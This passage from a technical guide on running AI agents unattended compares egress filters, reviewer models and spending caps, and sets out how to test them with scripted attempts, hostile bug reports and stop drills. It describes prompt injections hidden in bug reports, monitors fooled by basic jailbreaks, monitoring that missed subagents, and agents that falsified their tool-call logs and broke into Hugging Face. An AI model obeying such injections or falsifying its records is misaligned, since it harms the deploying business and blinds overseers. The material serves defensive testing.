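Improving one control may also add no protection overall. When Yang added rules for cloud systems to the rule layer, the layer's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when the layer was combined with three reviewers, the extra rules stopped no additional attacks, because the reviewers already caught the attacks those rules caught.

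These results come from actions that nobody had adapted to get past the controls, and an attacker who knew the rules could write one that matched none of them. The rules also missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a cloud-systems collection that they had not been written for. Yang found no sign that the rules and reviewers failed together, but had too little data to establish that their failures were independent.

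In Yang's study, reviewers could answer "review", which passes the decision to a person. One model that used this answer often missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if "review" counted as a catch and 9.8% if it did not. In an unattended run, "review" is a catch only if the harness holds the action until someone answers. Before using a published miss rate, a team should check whether these answers were counted as catches and what its own harness does with them.

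### Remove each control in turn

A simple way to rank the repository agent's controls is to remove one, recalculate the disclosures and put it back:

| Controls in place | Disclosures a month if failures are independent | If the reviewer misses everything sent to an approved domain |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reviewer | 0.00425 | 0.025 |
| Filter only | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Reviewer only | 0.085 | 0.106 |
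| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last column, removing the reviewer changes nothing, because the filter already stops everything the reviewer would have caught. Removing the filter leaves the reviewer to miss all of the uploads to approved domains and 17% of the others:

0.5 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.17) = 0.106.

Removing the filter raises disclosures about fourfold, to more than one a year, so the filter ranks first. This version raises the reviewer's overall miss rate to about 21%. If the miss rate stayed at 17%, removing the filter would lead to 0.085 disclosures a month, or about one a year, and the filter would still rank first.

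The reviewer is useful as a backup even though its calculated contribution is zero. If someone misconfigured the filter to allow every destination, the reviewer would cut disclosures from 0.5 a month to 0.106. Removing one control at a time undervalues this kind of backup. In the extreme case of two firewalls with identical lists, removing either one alone has no effect, so both appear useless, even though removing both would eliminate the protection they provide.

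Nuclear engineers have a similar method. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Vesely, Davis and colleagues defined two measures of a safety feature's importance. Risk achievement worth is how much the risk would rise if the feature failed, and risk reduction worth is how much it would fall if the feature were perfect. The first helps engineers decide which features to keep reliable, and the second which to improve. NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* cautions that different measures give different insights, and says that an expert panel makes the final decision about a component's category.

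The reviewer's risk achievement worth is 1, meaning that the risk is the same without it. But a perfect reviewer would eliminate the remaining disclosures, so it may be worth improving. Catching half of the uploads to approved domains would halve the disclosures, to 0.0125 a month, but even catching every upload to other addresses would not reduce them while the filter works. Anthropic has since made its reviewer check whether the destination of a `git` upload is public, private or trusted, which should help with uploads to approved domains.

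*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) found the same effect in a working gateway from the researchers' own group. The gateway screens tool calls in several stages and sends borderline cases to a small model. The researchers corrected a fault in that model and later replaced it with a much stronger one, but neither change made much difference across 25,000 prompts. The gateway blocked most borderline cases whatever the model decided, and the model could release only 152 of them, all of which were attacks.

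Their study also shows that the effect of removing a control depends on what happens to the cases it would have judged. Switching off the same stage changed as few as 12 decisions or as many as 674. The calculation for the repository agent assumes that without a reviewer, the harness allows the actions the reviewer would have judged. If the harness refused them instead, removing the reviewer would prevent disclosures but probably also most of the night's work. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş looked at 19 layered defences and found that 16 had been evaluated by removing or isolating parts, but only one fully stated what happened to the cases a removed part would have handled. This is a reason for teams to be cautious about published rankings based on removing controls.

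### Why the 17% figure does not transfer to injections

Anthropic tuned its reviewer to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, and most of the misses behind the 17% figure were actions it wrongly classified as authorised by the user. The miss rate for prompt injections may be lower when a hostile file tells the agent to upload code to a stranger's account, because nothing in the user's request resembles consent, but it may be higher if the attacker can make the upload look like part of the task.

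In Anthropic's other tests, the reviewer's miss rate ranged from 5.7% to 12%. The 5.7% rate is for artificial attempts to send data out. That test is the closest match to the repository agent's risk, but it did not focus on approved domains.

The test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude in auto mode is also the wrong source for the reviewer's effectiveness, because it measured the reviewer together with the agent's own resistance. The example already assumes that the agent follows only 5% of hostile instructions, so using that result for the reviewer would count the agent's resistance twice. The reviewer also had very little to catch in that test, because attacks on Claude rarely succeeded even with the reviewer switched off.

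The filter ranks first whether the reviewer misses 5.7% or 50% of uploads to other addresses. Removing the filter results in 0.052 disclosures a month at the lower miss rate and 0.26 at the higher one, both more than the 0.025 that results from removing the reviewer.

The filter's 5% is the less reliable input because it depends on the mix of attacks, which attackers can change. Once they learn that uploads to the code-hosting site get through, they may send everything there. Both controls would then miss every attempt, and disclosures would rise to 0.5 a month, or six a year. The useful change then would be to allow uploads only to the company's own repository.

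### When the permitted action is the harm

If a retailer's agent pays refunds through a payment service, an attacker can try to steal money by submitting a false claim. An egress filter gives almost no protection against this fraud because the agent would pay the claim through the same approved connection it uses for genuine ones.

A cap in the payment service works much better. If it allows at most $50 a refund and 40 refunds a day, the agent can lose at most

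$50 × 40 = $2,000 a day.

The cap sets the same limit whether the agent is attacked or makes mistakes on its own, and it requires no estimate of how often attacks succeed. To compare the controls, suppose that 5,000 recent orders are each eligible for one refund and that the largest order was $600. These figures and the caps are invented.

| Control removed | Most the agent can refund in a day |
|---|---|
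| None | $2,000 |
| Egress filter | $2,000 |
| Reviewer model | $2,000 |
| Limit of $50 a refund | 40 × $600 = $24,000 |
| Limit of 40 refunds a day | 5,000 × $50 = $250,000 |

The limit on the number of refunds ranks first here, although a retailer with few orders and expensive products might get the opposite result. The reviewer may reduce the average loss by preventing some false refunds, but it does not reduce the maximum loss, because a reviewer that usually catches false claims could miss all 40 in one day.

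This maximum is closely related to OpenAI's maximum completed effect, which depends on when the next independent decision comes. If someone checks the refunds each morning and can stop the next run, the maximum completed effect in refunds is $2,000. If nobody checks the Friday, Saturday and Sunday runs until Monday morning, it is $6,000. The allowance's automatic daily reset is not an independent decision, so a daily cap needs either a regular check or a second cap on the total.

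Blast radius is broader and covers all the harm still possible after the enforced controls are applied. For the refund agent, this includes the money, any customer records it can read and send out, and the delay to genuine customers if false claims use up the day's allowance. The payment cap doesn't protect the records, but the egress filter might. Even for one agent, the best control depends on which part of the blast radius the team wants to reduce.

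For the repository agent, the most serious outcome might be the disclosure of the entire codebase through the approved site. The loss is the same size whether this is likely to happen once in 20 years or once in 40 months. A reviewer model can make disclosure less likely, but because its judgement is advisory, it doesn't limit how much code could be disclosed. Giving the agent access only to the code it needs does limit the amount. Teams need to estimate both the likelihood and the size of a loss, because a rare loss may still be too large to accept and a small one may be tolerable even if it happens every month.

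An experiment in *APEX* (2026) shows that a control's importance depends on the attack. The system's first layer rejects tools and effects the user hasn't authorised. Its second uses probes to detect when an agent has adopted a forbidden instruction within an apparently legitimate action. On one benchmark, removing the first layer raised attack success from 0% to 57.6%, while removing the second had no effect. On two others, removing the second layer raised attack success more, to 6.45%, compared with 4.15% and 2.23% for removing the first.

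*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) proposes recording such differences in a table that shows how much each control contributes to each safety outcome. The paper designs the experiment but leaves the full version for later work. It also excludes one control because the storage system enforces it and the test software cannot switch it off. A team with a similar control would have to estimate its contribution by calculation.

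A control's value depends as much on the other controls as on the risk. The repository agent's reviewer cuts disclosures nearly sixfold when it fails independently of the filter, but doesn't reduce them when both trust the same domain. Removing that domain from the reviewer's trusted list may make the reviewer valuable without any improvement to its model.

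## Test the controls, record the exception and decide whether to run

Any estimate of what gets past a firewall or a refund cap assumes that the control is configured correctly. A typo in a firewall rule can let all traffic through, and the team may not notice before an attacker does. Before the first unattended run, the team should try to cause each harm the controls are meant to prevent, and record why it accepts those controls in place of human approval. Someone with the authority to refuse should then decide whether the agent may run.

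### Attempt each forbidden effect

OpenAI recommends testing controls at the boundary they protect, on the expected route and on plausible ways around it. For the shop's coding agent, a tester lists the effects the agent must never cause and tries to cause each one with a short script. The script runs inside the agent's virtual machine with the agent's credentials but without the model, because if the model refused a request to send out a password, the firewall would remain untested.

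| Attempt | What should stop it | Where to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Send a fake password to an unlisted address | Firewall | Firewall log, and a test server outside the company |
| Hide the fake password in a domain-name lookup | Restricted name servers | Lookup log of a test domain |
| Change the harness's settings | Read-only settings | The file itself, read from outside the machine |
| Plant a `git` hook in the project folder | Upload program that ignores hooks | No sign of the file the hook would create |
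| Merge a branch into the live code | Protected branch | Audit log of the code-hosting site |
| Make one tool call more than the cap | Harness | Harness log |

The tester has to confirm which control stopped each attempt. If an upload fails because the test server was down, that doesn't show that the firewall works. The tester should first run each script in a rehearsal copy with the control switched off, to check that the attempt can succeed, then repeat it with the control on. To test a backup control, the tester switches off the main one, which would otherwise stop the attempt first.

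The evidence should come from sources the agent cannot tamper with. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators found that some agents had learned to falsify their tool calls, so the commands in the transcripts no longer matched what the agents had done. This affected roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed.

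OpenAI also recommends testing tools in combination, because a shell with open network access can get around the limits on every other tool. The tester should also run some ordinary tasks, since someone will soon turn off a control that blocks the shop's normal test command.

### Put hostile content in normal inputs

The next tests use the whole agent, including the model. A tester takes a real bug report, such as the one about lower-case discount codes, and adds a request to attach the settings file "so that support can reproduce the fault". Other versions put the request in a hidden part of the report, in a package's documentation or in a tool's reply. The report should still describe a real bug, because an input that contains only an attack is unrealistic and easy to recognise.

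In each trial, the agent ignores the instruction, tries to follow it but is stopped by a boundary, or causes the forbidden effect. Only the last is a failure of the whole arrangement, but blocked attempts are worth counting because they show how much the shop depends on its enforced controls.

In at least some trials, the agent should hand the task to a subagent. Charnock and colleagues report that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 and found that it missed subagents' calls entirely.

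Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn of this in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. They add that current evaluations only partly reflect real conditions and that small changes in wording can alter the results. The tester can reduce the difference in behaviour by mixing hostile reports with ordinary ones and running them on the usual schedule. The scripted attempts are less affected by test conditions or wording, because a firewall applies the same rules during a test as in normal use.

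### Rehearse stopping the run

The person who would be on call at night should practise stopping a live test run while a subagent is working and a job is waiting in a queue. They should stop the process and revoke the credentials as separate steps. The tester then tries a token copied before the revocation, looks for processes still running and checks whether the queued job went ahead. Estimates of how much damage a run could do should use the time from the alert to the agent's last effect as the delay.

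OpenAI advises running two drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, one for a compromised tool and one for an attempted transfer of sensitive data. It also advises writing down the conditions for restarting each deployment. The drills are a good time to check whether killing the process loses the last few minutes of the log, since that is when responders most need a complete record. In the Hugging Face incident, investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because containers had reset or ended early.

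### What a clean result shows

Suppose the tester runs 300 different hostile reports and none causes a forbidden effect. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A failure rate of 1% or more would therefore produce no failures less than 5% of the time, so the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit.

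| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% failure rate could still be too high. If the shop receives ten hostile reports a month, about one a year would succeed. Someone who filed 300 reports would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean test therefore can't justify exposing anything the shop could not accept losing even once.

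The trials also have to be independent. As in the Trajectory Labs test, repeats of one attack may succeed or fail together, so thirty attacks run ten times each could count as only 30 trials, with a limit of 9.5%. Repeats have some value when a model is involved, because it may respond differently to the same text, but almost none for a firewall rule, which produces the same result every time. The scripted attempts should therefore cover as many routes as possible, and the hostile reports should vary in wording, purpose and hiding place.

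Even then, the 1% applies only to attacks like those tested. If the testers put every malicious instruction in the visible text of a bug report, the result doesn't cover instructions hidden in a package's documentation, and a real attacker will look for methods the testers left out.

One failure in 300 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. Whatever the percentage, the team should find out how the attack worked and close the route. It should then restart the count, because the earlier trials tested the controls as they were before the fix.

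### The record for an unattended coding agent

*PCI DSS v4.0.1*, PCI SSC's payment-card standard, includes a worksheet with six fields for each compensating control. It suits the shop's purpose well once the shop adds an owner, an expiry date and a list of events that trigger a review. The details in this example are invented.

| Field | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Constraint | The agent prepares fixes for checkout faults reported overnight. The shop has four developers and no night shift, and each fault costs sales until someone fixes it. |
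| Original objective | A developer approves each file change and shell command. This blocks harmful actions, checks them against the task, records who agreed and lets someone end the run. |
| Added risk | A hostile bug report could steer the agent for hours. Mistakes could build up until morning. |
| Substitute | The agent works only on reports that a developer has labelled. It has one repository, invented customer data and a new virtual machine for each run. It can connect only to the model provider, under the shop's own account, and to a server of approved packages. A reviewer model checks shell commands. A separate program uploads one branch, and a developer must approve any merge. The harness ends the run after 300 tool calls, two hours or three refusals. Logs go to a store the agent cannot reach. |
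| Validation | The expected boundary stopped all 24 scripted attempts. In 300 varied hostile reports, the agent tried to follow 11 and completed no forbidden effect. At 02:00 the on-call developer stopped a run and revoked its access in six minutes. A colleague who did not build the controls ran the tests. |
| Upkeep | Scripted attempts every week, new hostile reports every month and a stop drill every quarter. A developer reads the refused calls each morning. |
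| Owner | The head of engineering, who accepts that a run may be wasted, or that a developer may miss a harmful change in review. |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027. After that date the scheduler will not start the job without a renewed record. |
| Review triggers | A new tool, model, data source, permission or approved address, or any completed forbidden effect. |

The constraint is the weakest entry in the record. Nobody merges the fix before eight in the morning, so an assessor could ask why the agent can't start at eight, when a developer could answer its prompts. The shop would need to show what problem the delay would cause. It set the approval requirement itself, so it may accept a weaker reason than the card industry would, but it should record the real reason.

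The colleague's review of every merge can't count as a substitute on its own, but the card standard lets an organisation combine an existing requirement with new controls, such as the network limits and the reviewer model here.

Someone who was not involved should be able to follow the record. The PCI Security Standards Council expects documentation to show how a control meets its objective without relying on undocumented context, and bars assessors from assessing controls they helped design or implement. A four-person team may struggle to separate these roles, but it can at least have the person who did the least building run the tests. If the agent could affect card data, the team should also consult the Council's supplement on security considerations for AI systems, which Malone (2026) announced in September in *Just Published*.

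Under the card standard, an assessor must re-examine every compensating control each year. A year is probably too long to wait when an agent's model and tools may change several times in that period. OpenAI recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different environment. The shop can choose which tests to repeat based on what changed. A new model makes the hostile-report results out of date but doesn't affect the firewall. A new approved address requires new scripts as well as new reports. Providers can also change a hosted model without renaming it, so the shop should fix the version where its provider allows this.

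### Official guidance and developers' practice

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They say a person should approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. For moderate-stakes actions, they suggest approval by several agents. High-stakes actions would also need a person's approval.

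Approval by several agents is probably weaker than it sounds, because the reviewer models in Yang's tests tended to miss the same actions. A fixed limit would usually be a better second check.

The agencies list "network egress" among the actions that may need a person's approval, alongside system resets and the deletion of critical records. This is difficult to apply literally, because if a person had to approve every outgoing connection, a coding agent running overnight could not contact its model. A reasonable reading is that a person can approve particular destinations before the run, as the shop does, and that the agent must stop if it needs another.

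AI developers give some agents much more freedom inside their own companies. According to Charnock and colleagues, these agents often work with high autonomy, access sensitive systems and take actions that affect the developer's own infrastructure. A reasonable argument for this freedom is that a person who approves nearly every approval prompt adds little protection, while a well-tested boundary works at any hour and lets the agent do more.

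The developers' own boundaries have had gaps, though. METR's tester spent three weeks on Anthropic's monitoring and found that basic jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) reliably fooled the monitors, even when the monitors had a warning about the attack. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but those monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. These were short assessments of narrow areas, so they don't establish how common such gaps are. But an ordinary company should expect to find gaps in its own boundaries, because it knows far less about these models than their developers do.

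The agencies and OpenAI both advise starting with narrow access and widening it as evidence accumulates, but they differ over how far it can widen. The agencies write partly for defence and critical infrastructure, where a single failure can be very serious, and they illustrate their advice with invented scenarios instead of measured results. OpenAI sells agents, and its guide allows them more freedom. For a company like the shop, the agencies' rule seems right for effects that nobody can undo, but too strict for work within tested limits that the shop can easily reverse, such as edits on a branch.

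### EU and US requirements

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what the system is for. Software that screens job applicants can be high-risk, while the shop's coding agent probably isn't. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to monitor it, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

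The article does not require a person to approve each action, except in remote biometric identification, where two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A high-risk agent could perhaps run unattended under this wording, but its provider would have to explain how anyone oversees it effectively overnight.

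These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The text adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU (2026) sets two application dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes were previously due to be covered from 2 August 2026;
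- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of EU product rules listed in Annex I.

Systems on the market before the relevant date get a grace period, which ends if the provider significantly changes the design. Replacing an agent's model or giving the agent new powers might count as such a change, so a company relying on the grace period should have these changes also trigger a legal review.

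In the United States, NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* lists single agents and groups of agents among the planned subjects. NIST renamed the project COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". On 2 December, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* had a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive systems from January 2026, but still no overlay for agents. Until one appears, a team can use the existing catalogue, which NIST considers a common foundation for AI and other software, but the team must work out the adjustments for agents itself.

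### Four possible decisions

The owner can now compare the test results with the most serious effect the agent could still complete.

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Run | An enforced control stopped every forbidden effect in the tests, the stop drill was fast enough, and the owner could accept the worst remaining effect if it happened tonight. |
| Run with less authority | The agent fails one of those conditions because of access it can do without. The team removes that access and tests again. |
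| Hold outputs for review | The unacceptable effect is a merge, message, payment or similar step that can wait, and someone has time to review it properly. |
| Refuse | A serious effect remains that the team can neither block, hold nor afford, or a rule requires a person to be present. |

The owner should first judge how large the worst effect could be, because 300 clean trials don't show that a loss that would close the business is unlikely enough to accept. If the unacceptable effect is a leak during the run, holding outputs won't prevent it, so the team has to remove the data or the connection.

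Some parts of a job can run unattended while others wait for a person. The shop would run its coding agent overnight and hold the proposed merge for a developer. Its refund agent could pay missed discounts unattended, within its fixed limits, and leave claims for missing items until morning.

Suppose the shop also wanted an agent to change the structure of its live order database at night. A mistake could corrupt every new order, restoring a backup would lose the orders placed since it was made, and the agent needs the dangerous permission to do the job. The owner should refuse the unattended run. The agent could still write the change and test it on a copy overnight, and a developer could apply it the next day with someone watching.
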